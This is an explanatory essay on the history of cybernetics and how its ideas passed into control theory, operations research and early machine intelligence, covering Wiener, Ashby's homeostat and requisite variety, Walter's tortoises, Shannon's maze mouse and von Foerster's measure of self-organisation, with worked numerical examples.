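# Cybernetics as early artificial intelligence, and its passage into operations research, control theory and machine learning

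## What was cybernetics, and what fields stood beside it in 1950?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), formed the name from the Greek word for a steersman and introduced it in *Cybernetics* (1948). The field's central idea is feedback, which means using the result of an action to decide the next one. A helmsman uses feedback to correct course when the bow swings too far to port, and a thermostat uses it to cut the fuel when the house gets too warm. Wiener and others in the field thought that a hand reaching for a glass of water is guided in the same way, and some of them expected feedback to explain much more about how the mind works.

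Control theory and operations research, two neighbouring fields, already had their own methods. Engineers had worked out the mathematics of feedback before Wiener's book appeared. Operations research, which uses mathematical models to improve decisions, had grown out of work done during the Second World War, as had cybernetics.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a ship is 8 degrees off its heading. At each step the steering gear measures the error and corrects a fixed fraction of it, called the gain, k. The remaining error is the old error multiplied by 1 − k. The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error.

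A gain of 0.5 halves the error with each correction. A gain of 1.5 overcorrects, so the ship swings past its heading, but each swing is half the size of the last. A gain of 2.5 leaves the ship further off after every correction. Any gain between 0 and 2 brings the ship back eventually, and a gain of 1 does it in one step.

That changes if the gear is slow and each correction responds to the error one step earlier. The new error then equals the present error minus k times the previous one. At the first step there is no earlier error to correct, so the error stays at 8.

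| Gain k | Errors with no delay | Errors with a delay of one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | 8, 8, −12, −32, −2, 78, 83 |

Once the rule is delayed by one step, a gain of 1, which was perfect before, produces an oscillation that never dies out, and a gain of 1.5, which used to settle, makes the error grow without limit. If the error changes by a constant factor r at each step, the delayed rule requires r² = r − k. For any gain k above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √k per step. The swings shrink only if k is below 1, so the delay has halved the range of safe gains.

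Engineers call this kind of oscillation "hunting". It is a constant danger in a servomechanism, an automatic device that makes an output follow a command by feeding back the difference between them. Wiener's favourite example was a ship's steering engine, which makes the rudder follow commands from the wheel.

### From anti-aircraft guns to a theory of purpose

Wiener's work on anti-aircraft gunnery led him to feedback. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and soon began working with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting the paths of aircraft. According to the historian Peter Galison, in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), a shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's current position was sure to miss.

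Extending the plane's course in a straight line predicts its position fairly well until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to dodge. The pilot can dodge only in limited ways, because too sharp a turn causes a blackout and may break up the aircraft, the control surfaces take time to act, and a frightened pilot tends to fall back on training. Wiener and Bigelow therefore treated the track as a time series (a run of measurements over time) and looked for the operation on its past that would minimize the average squared error of the forecast. Apparatus that followed smooth curves very closely oscillated when it met small irregularities, so they had to trade accuracy against stability, and the best compromise depended on the statistics of the paths.

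The predictor failed as a weapon. By Galison's account, it worked for only a couple of seconds ahead, ten seconds was too far, and one pilot's record was of little use in predicting another's flight. Wiener wrote more gently that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus for curved paths, but that the government did use the mathematics for smoothing data. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, agrees that the prototype was unsuccessful in practice but considers the statistical approach seminal.

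Feedback became part of the work because the system included people. Wiener needed equations for a human gun-pointer's reaction time and tendency to overcorrect. He and Bigelow concluded that voluntary movement itself runs on feedback. Someone picking up a pencil keeps reducing the remaining distance to it, without choosing which muscles to contract. If so, the feedback loop should be able to fail as a steering engine's does, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth immediately said yes. The condition is called purpose tremor, and it often goes with injury to the cerebellum.

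In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a general scheme for studying any object through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside what it is made of. They defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. In some purposeful behaviour, signals from the goal correct the action while it is going on. A target-seeking torpedo behaves this way, but a snake's strike is too fast to be corrected by sight. They called the corrected kind "teleological", reviving an old word that scientists distrusted because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one. They avoided this problem by defining teleology as control by negative feedback, which requires only a measurement of the present error.

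The likeness between a hunting machine and a trembling patient is suggestive, but two systems can oscillate alike for different reasons, and the 1943 paper only proposed that the cerebellum controls the feedback. Wiener and Rosenblueth ran a more exacting test in Mexico in 1946. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically, measured how single nerve impulses travelled round the circuit, and calculated the rhythm with the methods servo engineers used for hunting. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. Most of the observed rhythms lay between 12 and 17, though some were as low as 7 or as high as 30. The agreement was a quantitative success, but for only one reflex. Wiener thought the work too hurried to publish without repeating it.

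Cybernetics began, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, by taking negative feedback, long familiar to engineers, and generalising it as far as it would go. Much of this work was done collaboratively, including at ten conferences funded by the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and all but one were held in New York, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”*. At the first conference, in March 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke on digital computers, Wiener on self-regulating machines and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson on the need for better theory in the social sciences. Later meetings covered language, psychoanalysis and the signals of army ants.

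The title of the meetings changed repeatedly, and the participants adopted the word "cybernetics" only at the sixth, in March 1949. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer daunted by the length of the existing title, proposed it, and according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, Wiener left the room to hide his tears. The biologist Max Delbrück, invited in 1948, later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The same summary lists no economist or political scientist at any of the ten meetings, although Wiener and von Neumann had told the first meeting that their models would be useful in both subjects. Wiener did count the economist Oskar Morgenstern as an adviser, but he considered the theory of games, on which Morgenstern and von Neumann had written together, closely related to cybernetics rather than part of it.

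### The engineers who had feedback already

Regulators go back to Greek water clocks, and by the end of the 1780s Matthew Boulton and James Watt were fitting a governor to their steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outward and close the steam valve. Governors could also oscillate instead of settling, and in an 1868 paper the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out conditions under which one stays stable. Wiener chose the name "cybernetics" partly as a tribute to that paper, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word.

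The decisive work came out of the telephone business. In August 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs, who was designing amplifiers for transcontinental lines, realised that he could make an amplifier more accurate by giving up some of its amplification. An amplifier multiplies a signal by some factor A, which drifts as the parts age. If a fraction β of the output is subtracted from the input, the whole device multiplies the signal by A/(1 + Aβ). With A at 10,000 and β at 0.01, this is 99.0. If A then falls by half, the result is still 98.0.

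A loop like this may also start to howl. Black's colleague Harry Nyquist found the test for this in 1932. The engineer cuts the loop open, sends in waves of every frequency, and records how much each has grown and how far it lags when it returns. A wave that would return at full strength and in step with itself can continue for ever, as the six-step swing in the table does at a gain of 1. Nyquist plotted the measurements as a curve and showed that the loop is unstable if the curve encircles one critical point. Engineers could apply the test to a device without having any equations for it. Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Labs, added measures of how close a stable loop is to instability.

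Meanwhile, builders of servomechanisms were working on the same problem without realizing it. In 1934 Harold Hazen of MIT published a theory of these devices that Bennett (1984), in *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms*, ranks beside the papers of Maxwell and Nyquist. Yet Bissell finds that Hazen, like nearly everyone at the time, did not appreciate how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier. The two traditions met during the war in the American laboratories that worked on aiming guns. Textbooks followed quickly. Caltech's *Early books on control theory* lists Albert Hall's book on servomechanisms in 1943 and books by Bode and LeRoy MacColl in 1945.

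So control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a desired behaviour, did not begin as a branch of cybernetics, and if anything cybernetics borrowed from it. The formula for a feedback loop in Wiener's book is Black's with different letters, Wiener sent readers to MacColl for the exact treatment of hunting, and MacColl's methods were among those Wiener and Rosenblueth used on the cat. Wiener did give engineers the statistical theory of prediction and filtering, which they used for a long time.

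### Operations research

Operations research ("operational research" in Britain) is the use of mathematical models to improve decisions in armed forces, firms and governments. It took shape in the Second World War, when scientists studied how the Royal Air Force hunted submarines and where to place radar stations. In a 1954 history excerpted by INFORMS, the American professional society, Florence Trefethen thought its distinguishing achievement was to consider a problem in relation to the entire operation. *What is a Systems Approach?* (Ryan, 2008) calls it the scientific approach to management, which it became after 1945 as its practitioners moved into industry.

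Linear programming, on which George Dantzig worked in the late 1940s, is a good example of the mathematics of operations research. Suppose a workshop earns 30 dollars on a table and 20 on a chair. A table needs two hours of labour and a chair one, each uses one plank, and the workshop has 100 hours and 80 planks. Making only tables earns 1,500 dollars and making only chairs earns 1,600. The best plan, 20 tables and 60 chairs, earns 1,800 and uses all the labour and wood. Dantzig's method finds such plans even with hundreds of products and limits. It works out the whole plan beforehand from a model assumed to be correct, whereas a feedback loop like the steering gear above can work without much of a model because it keeps measuring its error.

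In 1950 operations research had no American society. More than 70 people from universities, the military and business founded one on 26 May 1952 (INFORMS, 2020), and its journal began that November. After the war, many people thought operations research might become a super-profession that absorbed trades such as time-and-motion study, cost accounting and market research (INFORMS, 2015).

The mathematician Warren Weaver connects this field with Wiener's gunnery work. He ran the war research group that issued Wiener and Bigelow's report on prediction. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* also describes Weaver's part in combat analysis, in which the group gathered scattered data on equipment and battle results and Weaver pressed American officers to consider British papers on the theory of air combat. This shared patronage shows that the two circles were connected,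 but it is weak evidence that ideas about feedback passed between them.

### Two claims about cybernetics

Cybernetics is often described as an early form of artificial intelligence. This is partly right. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* points out that research on neural networks already belonged to cybernetics when John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. But Pickering sees the symbolic AI of the 1950s, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by programs, as having a quite different picture of the brain from the cybernetic one. Cybernetics conferences also discussed ants and neurosis, so the field plainly had aims besides building clever machines.

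The other claim is that operations research absorbed cybernetics. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), calls it "a science which seems to have dissolved into the others", a looser idea that doesn't single out one field. "Absorbed" can mean that a method passed from one field to the other, in which case there should be evidence of this in a particular paper or person's work. It can also mean only that both fields use the same equations, but this doesn't prove that one took over the other, since Hazen's and Nyquist's groups had matching mathematics and neither had taken over the other. In the strongest sense, it means that operations research took over the whole programme, including its questions about brains and purpose as well as its techniques. If so, cyberneticians and their problems should appear in operations research societies and journals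 after 1952.

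## Why did cyberneticians call a feedback machine intelligent?

The fullest answer came from Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. He argued that purpose is behaviour guided by negative feedback, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had proposed in 1943, and that adaptation is feedback that acts on the machine's own settings. He took intelligence to be the power to select appropriately, finding the few actions or answers that serve a goal among the many that do not. On this view a clever person has far more power of selection than a thermostat, but nothing in principle stops a machine from matching the person.

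### Feedback on the settings

A thermostat has a purpose in the 1943 sense, but it never gets better at achieving it, and Ashby wanted to explain creatures that do improve. His example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, dab at it with a paw or walk almost into it. Later it sits just close enough to keep warm. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked what sort of mechanism could improve like this when its parts contain no information about fires. A builder cannot specify the right behaviour for each part separately, because that behaviour depends on what the other parts are doing. For example, a tongue movement that is harmless while the teeth are parting is a mistake when they are closing.

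Ashby started from the variables, such as temperature, that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive, and called them essential variables. An animal is adapted when it and its surroundings together form a stable system that holds those variables within their limits. Ordinary feedback does this if its settings are right. If they are wrong, an essential variable sooner or later leaves its limits, and this can trigger a change of settings. Ashby used the term ultrastability for a system's ability to change its own settings until it becomes stable again.

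Ashby compared an ordinary autopilot with an ultrastable one, each with the ailerons connected in reverse. The ordinary autopilot responds to a slight roll by increasing it, and never corrects the error. The ultrastable one also increases the roll at first, but once the roll becomes large, it starts changing its own connections and keeps the first ones that bring the plane level.

The ship's steering gear from the previous section can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose crossed wires give the gear a gain of −0.5, so each correction increases the error by half instead of reducing it. The ship starts 8 degrees off its heading. After every three corrections, if the ship is more than 20 degrees off, the gear switches to the next gain on a list of randomly chosen gains.

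| Gain in use | Error after each of three corrections | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12, 18, 27 | Over 20, so the gear takes the next gain |
| 2.5 | −41, 61, −91 | Over 20, so the gear takes the next gain |
| 0.5 | −46, −23, −11 | Within 20, so the gain stays |

The gear recovers without any information about the crossed wires, but the waiting period matters. The ship is still 46 degrees off one correction after the good gain comes into use, so a gear that checked after every correction would have discarded that gain. Ashby pointed out the same problem in his own system, where a trial that is too short ends before a good setting can succeed, and one that is too long lets a bad setting do serious damage.

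Whether to call this learning depends partly on how the system is described. In lecture notes on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) points out that an ultrastable system can be described as one complicated regulator that copes with both small, frequent disturbances and occasional large changes, or as a simple regulator that copes with the small disturbances and reorganises itself after a large change. Only the second description gives a reason to say that the system has learned, and it depends on treating the system's fast changes as behaviour and its slow ones as settings.

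### The homeostat

Ashby completed a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in March 1948. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. The unit turned this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre and sent it to coils in the other three units and to one of its own. The coils pushed on the magnets, so each magnet affected all the others.

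Each current from another unit passed through two controls before reaching a coil. One set the current's direction and the other set how much of it got through. With some settings, all four magnets came to rest at the centre, and if someone pushed one aside, they returned there together. With other settings, the magnets moved away from the centre at increasing speed.

For the second feedback loop, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which put a different set of values from a published table of random numbers into the circuit. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and the unit's switch moved on by one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. They stepped through their positions in a fixed order, so the running machine did not depend on chance, but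 its search was blind because that order was unrelated to whatever had gone wrong.

Ashby first tested a single homeostat unit that fed back into itself, and reversed its wiring by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new position happened to steady the magnet. When he reversed the wiring again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch then arrived at a value that reversed the effect of the second on the first, and the two reversals cancelled out. In another run he repeatedly reversed one connection until the machine reached a setting that was stable with the connection either way, and it stayed there. Wiener called the homeostat "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

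Ashby listed the homeostat's failures and argued that some of them counted in its favour. He wanted to copy the living brain, so a good copy ought to fail where brains fail. A homeostat whose limits are in the wrong place does nothing about a danger, just as an animal has no defence against a tasteless poison. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, whose mother had more than once found her leaning against a hot stove. A homeostat also cannot learn to avoid a state that sets off a sudden disaster, and traps catch animals in the same way. This is weak evidence that the machine resembles the brain, because anything that learns only from its own mistakes will fail when the first mistake is fatal, however it works inside.

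He saw two other failings in the machine. It went from complete failure to complete success in one step, whereas a puppy learning to walk improves gradually. It also lost its earlier adaptations. After adapting to one environment and then to a second, it had to start afresh on returning to the first, whereas a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two.

### Why blind search does not scale

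The most serious difficulty was how long the machine would take to find a stable setting. Ashby supposed that a setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and that the machine takes a second on average to find one that is. A setting has one chance in a thousand of being stable in all of three environments, so finding one takes a hundred seconds on average. Finding one that is stable in all of twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

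The number of parts has the same effect. Suppose a machine has 1,000 variables, and each has an even chance of reaching its correct value on any try. The time the machine needs to get them all right depends on whether each variable can keep its correct value while the others change.

| How the 1,000 variables come right | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| All at the same moment | About 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits |
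| One after another, each staying right | About 2,000 |
| All in parallel, each staying right | About 11 |

The first figure, 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, follows from the chance of 1,000 coin tosses all coming up heads. In the second case, each variable takes two tries on average. In the third, each try corrects about half of the variables that are still wrong, so only about one is left after ten tries. Assuming one try a second, Ashby gave about eight minutes for the second case and half a second for the third. Those times do not follow from his own formulas, but the error hardly matters next to the first figure.

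A faster machine would not help much. It matters more whether partial success counts. In the first case, anything short of a complete solution is lost. Ashby compared the other cases to a growing crystal. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules and would never form if they all had to fall into place at once, but each molecule can join separately and stay. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated Ashby's original design inside a robot meant to seek light and found that adding units made it take longer.

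Ashby therefore proposed machines whose parts are connected some of the time and independent the rest. Completely separate parts settle quickly but cannot represent a complex animal, while completely connected parts can represent one but are slow to settle. His intermediate design used variables that stay constant for long periods. While such a variable is constant, no changes pass through it, so the system temporarily divides into smaller pieces, and each can settle without upsetting the others. His example was a learner driver who can only just keep to the middle of the road and seems to steer for the pavement when trying to change gear. With practice, the two actions stop interfering with each other.

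This works only for problems that can be divided into parts and solved separately. A lock that opens only when all 1,000 of its switches are right gives no sign of partial progress, and rearranging the machine will not change that. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, argued that most of the world can be divided. Turning a page does not change the lights or move the table, and if everything affected everything else, organised life could not persist. That is a reasonable assumption about the world in general, but it doesn't tell a designer where to divide a particular problem.

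The same book gives a more extreme example. A search for one particular atom among the 10⁷³ or so in the visible universe would never finish at a million atoms a second, but it would take just over four minutes if the searcher could ask, once a second, which half of the remaining atoms contained it. This method requires something that can answer questions about whole groups of possibilities, and the homeostat's second loop registered only whether the current setting had failed.

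### How much must a regulator select?

Ashby also worked out the minimum amount of selection any regulator must do, which he measured by variety, the number of distinct states a system can take. Regulation is like a game in which a disturbance picks a row of a table, and the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

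| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | d |
| 2 | d | **a** |
| 3 | **b** | e |
| 4 | e | **b** |
| 5 | **c** | f |
| 6 | f | **c** |

No outcome occurs twice in the same column, so each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, and two responses can produce it for at most two. Six disturbances therefore lead to at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 outcomes, and the choices in bold achieve this minimum. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which is the law of requisite variety. Taking logarithms gives V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V is the logarithm of each number. For a given set of disturbances, only adding responses can lower this limit.

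When variety is measured in logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a choice between two possibilities. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. They deliver 576,000 bits of news a day about an enemy that can produce 10 million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, too few to match every move. Ashby connected the law to a theorem of Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory. Under this theorem, a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as the information it can carry.

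Ashby thought the law owed nothing to experiment because it concerns only how entries can be arranged in a table. Ryan also classes it as a mathematical theorem, not a physical law, and adds that much depends on how disturbances are counted. Disturbances that the same response can deal with do not count as distinct. An umbrella keeps off any number of different patterns of rain, so they count as one disturbance. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome appear several times in a column. If every outcome in the example appeared three times, two responses could in principle reduce six disturbances to a single outcome. Anyone applying the law to an army or a firm, as the management writer Stafford Beer later did, first has to know which disturbances the same response can deal with, and that is often the hard part.

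### The intelligence amplifier

The third step of the argument, from selection to intelligence, is most explicit in Ashby (1956), *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*. He began by claiming that answers are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, writing it takes about 73 yes-or-no choices. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, produce this sequence of choices more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may also write the equation, but will just as readily write that the sum equals 2. With some mathematical experience, the child stops writing the wrong versions. Ashby thought a genius was remarkable for discarding possibilities so well.

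Intelligence tests fitted this account. A child who names an object has selected one word out of all words, and Ashby found it hard to think of a problem that did not ultimately require an appropriate selection. In *What is an intelligent machine?* he wrote that machines and people both show their powers by appropriate selection, and that neither can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

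Ashby argued that a machine could select better than its designer, against the familiar objection that it can select only what the designer made it to select. He compared selection with energy. A stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory turning, which a medieval engineer might have thought impossible because no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Energy is still conserved, because the stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Selection can also happen in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. In Ashby's numerical example, a water bath may need 100 corrections of temperature a day, each a one-bit choice between raising and lowering, which makes 36,500 bits in a year. If making the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat multiplies them about 36 times.

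Ashby's amplifier would do the same for hard problems. His example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The designer would build a device that could come to rest only when reports from the economy showed that all three conditions held. Until then it would make random changes to the economy, much as the homeostat's switches did to its magnets. A workman using a 1,000-horsepower machine commands about ten thousand times the power of human muscles, and Ashby reckoned that an amplifier of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented the idea to the public with a bulldozer in place of the stoker.

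The argument refutes the objection that a machine can hold no more selection than its designer put in, but it does much less to show that the machine would be clever. Bits measure the amount of selection, not its difficulty. The thermostat performs 36 times as much selection as its maker, and nobody thinks it more intelligent. Ashby also described a secretary who finds a plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, but she relies mostly on the alphabetical order. In the economic example, Ashby meant the real economy, so every failed trial would change how people actually lived. If the parts of the economy interact strongly, the search would also need an impossible number of trials, as it would in a large homeostat, though he did discuss ways to shorten it. The introduction to a later reprint of the paper notes that artificial intelligence programs commonly work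 in the same basic way, generating possible chess moves or answers and then selecting among them, and agrees with Ashby that selecting is the hard part.

### What the regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved a narrower result than the title suggests, and did not show that everything able to control its surroundings must contain a model of them.

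They considered a system that takes various states with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each state, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes the outcomes least unpredictable, as measured by Shannon's entropy, which is zero when only one outcome ever occurs. Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two ways, one leading to outcome a and the other to outcome b. Always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. A best regulator therefore never lets one state lead to two outcomes. If several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of them, so the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

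Conant and Ashby called this dependence of responses on states a "model". In the six-row table above, the model is the rule "α for disturbances 1, 3 and 5, β for the rest". It contains no predictions or memory, and it treats three different disturbances as if they were one. If a single response were best in every state, the simplest best regulator would always give that response, whatever the system's state, and still satisfy the theorem.

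In the theorem, "good" also means only that outcomes are as predictable as possible, so a regulator that killed every patient would count as good. The theorem does not cover regulators that are merely adequate, or the many that cannot observe the state they are responding to. It does show that randomness does not help a regulator of this kind, and that its responses must be matched to the system's states wherever those states need different treatment. It does not support the stronger idea that an intelligent machine must build an internal model of the world.

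### Tortoises and a mouse

Other cyberneticians built machines that moved about, which made the case that a machine could have a purpose more vivid. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built his first "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949. Each was a three-wheeled cart under a shell, with two valves, two motors, a light sensor and a switch that closed when the shell hit something. The sensor turned with the steering wheel until it detected a light, and the tortoise then headed towards the light. A very bright light made it turn away. After a collision, the tortoise alternated between pushing and turning until it got free. As its battery ran down, bright light stopped repelling the tortoise, so it could enter a lit hutch and recharge.

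Tucker (2026), in *Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence*, values the tortoises as physical proof that fairly simple circuits can produce behaviour that looks purposive in a real environment. The first tortoises were purposive in the 1943 sense, but they had fixed settings and did not learn.

Walter described the tortoises in magazine articles and a popular book, *The Living Brain* (1953), and photographers recorded their paths by taking long exposures of tortoises carrying a light. These records show that particular runs happened, but not how often a tortoise failed to find its hutch. Walter's interpretations need more caution than his descriptions. In front of a mirror, a tortoise flickered and jigged about, and he suggested that in an animal this might pass as evidence of self-awareness. The circuit provides a simpler explanation, because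 the tortoise carried a lamp that went out when its sensor found a light. When the sensor found its own lamp's reflection, the lamp went out, so the sensor began sweeping again and the lamp came back on.

Shannon's mouse, Theseus, did learn, though most of the machinery was under the floor. The maze had 25 squares with movable walls. A motor-driven magnet under the maze pulled the small magnetised mouse along, and telephone relays stored the direction in which the mouse had last left each square. On the first run the mouse tried one direction after another, bumping into walls, until it reached the goal. On the second run it went straight to the goal.

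The stored directions lead to the goal because the relays keep only the mouse's latest exit from each square. If the mouse wandered into a dead end and came back, its later exit from a square replaced the earlier one. Along the stored path from any visited square, each exit happened later than the one before, so the path cannot loop and has to end at the goal. If someone moved a wall, the stored directions could form a loop, so Shannon included a counter that broke it by restarting the exploration.

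Shannon's machine is the better documented of the two. He demonstrated an early version, with a sensing finger in place of the mouse, at the Macy conference of March 1951. The printed proceedings contain his explanation and the participants' questions, and a Bell Labs film shows the mouse itself. The machine also illustrates Ashby's point about partial success. With four directions for each of 25 squares there are 4²⁵, about 10¹⁵, possible sets of directions, and testing complete sets at random would be hopeless. The mouse did not have to do this, because the machine stored the result for each square separately. But Shannon had divided the problem into squares beforehand, which the mouse could not have done itself.

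### Was it necessary to build them, and was it intelligence?

In 1946 the mathematician Alan Turing, who was designing a computer called the ACE, wrote to Ashby and advised him to run his experiments on it instead of building a special machine. A general-purpose computer can imitate any machine whose rules someone can write down, so the ACE could step through settings and keep the stable ones as magnets and switches would.

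Turing's advice came too early to be practical, because the ACE did not yet exist. A pilot version first ran in 1950, two years after the homeostat. Ashby also wanted a physical machine as an objective test of his reasoning, since it might behave in ways his equations had left out. But he agreed with Turing in principle. He wrote in 1956 that the material of a machine is irrelevant to cybernetics, which studies ways of behaving, and Battle's simulation does more or less what Turing had recommended. Turing's point does not undermine the idea of ultrastability, but it removes any reason to think that machine intelligence requires special feedback hardware.

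Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised a deeper objection in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982). He accepted that cybernetics had settled whether a mechanism can have a purpose, and credited the 1943 paper. But animals have purposes, and their intelligence has strong limits. Intelligence requires purpose, since a system demonstrates it by accomplishing harder and harder tasks, but having a purpose implies nothing about how hard a task the system can manage. Although Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, his point holds. The tortoises, for example, pursue lights and hutches and can do little else.

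Ashby's third step was meant to supply what purpose lacks. But "appropriate selection" describes a garden sieve as well as a mathematician, so they must differ in how hard their selections are and how they make them in a reasonable time. Ashby had shown that trying complete answers at random would take too long. His alternative needed a problem with separable parts, and in his demonstrations, as in Shannon's maze, a person had chosen the parts. Newell also noticed that doubters kept shifting their objection to whichever ability looked most doubtful at the time. They denied machines purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s, and in the 1960s some allowed that machines might solve problems but insisted that they could never really learn.

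## How was self-organisation supposed to produce intelligence?

From about 1958 to 1962 a group of cyberneticians tried to make machines that would start with little structure and acquire more from their surroundings, as a growing brain seems to do. In Ashby's demonstrations a person had divided each problem into parts, but this group wanted to specify neither the knowledge a machine needed nor the parts it should have. Heinz von Foerster, who had given the Macy meetings their name, was at the centre of the group. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) recalled McCulloch asking how neurons, which sometimes fire and sometimes don't, organise themselves into a highly reliable system.

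Ashby's idea of selection connected order with intelligence. An orderly system does some things and not others, so a machine that became more orderly in a way that suited its surroundings would be selecting appropriately, even though no designer had made the selection first. Getting a machine to become more orderly turned out to be fairly easy, but getting that order to suit its surroundings was hard.

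Ashby used the word "self-organizing" in the title of a 1947 paper, but a 1962 conference preface, cited in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, credits the term to a 1954 paper by Farley and Clark of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

### Measuring order

In a talk in Chicago on 5 May 1959, von Foerster proposed to measure order with a quantity that Shannon had called redundancy:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

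H is the system's entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over its states, where p is each state's probability. Hmax is the highest entropy the system could have, reached when all its states are equally likely. R is 0 in complete disorder and 1 when the state is certain. Von Foerster called a system self-organising as long as R is rising.

| Probabilities of the states | H (bits) | Hmax (bits) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
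| Eight states, each 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four of 1/64 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| One of the eight is certain | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| As in the second row, plus eight states that never occur | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the four most likely states contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25 bits, and the four rare ones together contribute 0.375 bits, for a total of 2 bits. A system that moves from the first row to the second has organised itself by a third.

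The third row shows that R cannot measure intelligence, because a machine jammed in one position has perfect order. Von Foerster knew this, and told a questioner that a system frozen into one state can no longer adapt and that the state may be the wrong one.

In the last row, R rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the system behaves exactly as before. By von Foerster's definition, a system can organise itself by growing, as Hmax rises while H stays the same. He saw that pouring sand into a bucket might then count as self-organisation, but replied that H would stay the same only if someone placed each new grain in the same order as the old ones. Ashby argued, in a 1961 handout quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, that Hmax can rise only if someone redefines the system, so only a fall in H should count as self-organisation.

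Gordon Pask, an English inventor of teaching machines, made much the same objection that year. In *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems*, Pask (1961) pointed out that a change in the maximum is a change in what the observer is talking about. A mushroom grows out of a mesh of fine threads, and once the mushroom has formed, an observer who was measuring the order among the threads has a different object to measure. Ashby's rule keeps the arithmetic consistent, but it leaves out the appearance of new structures, which researchers in the programme most wanted to explain.

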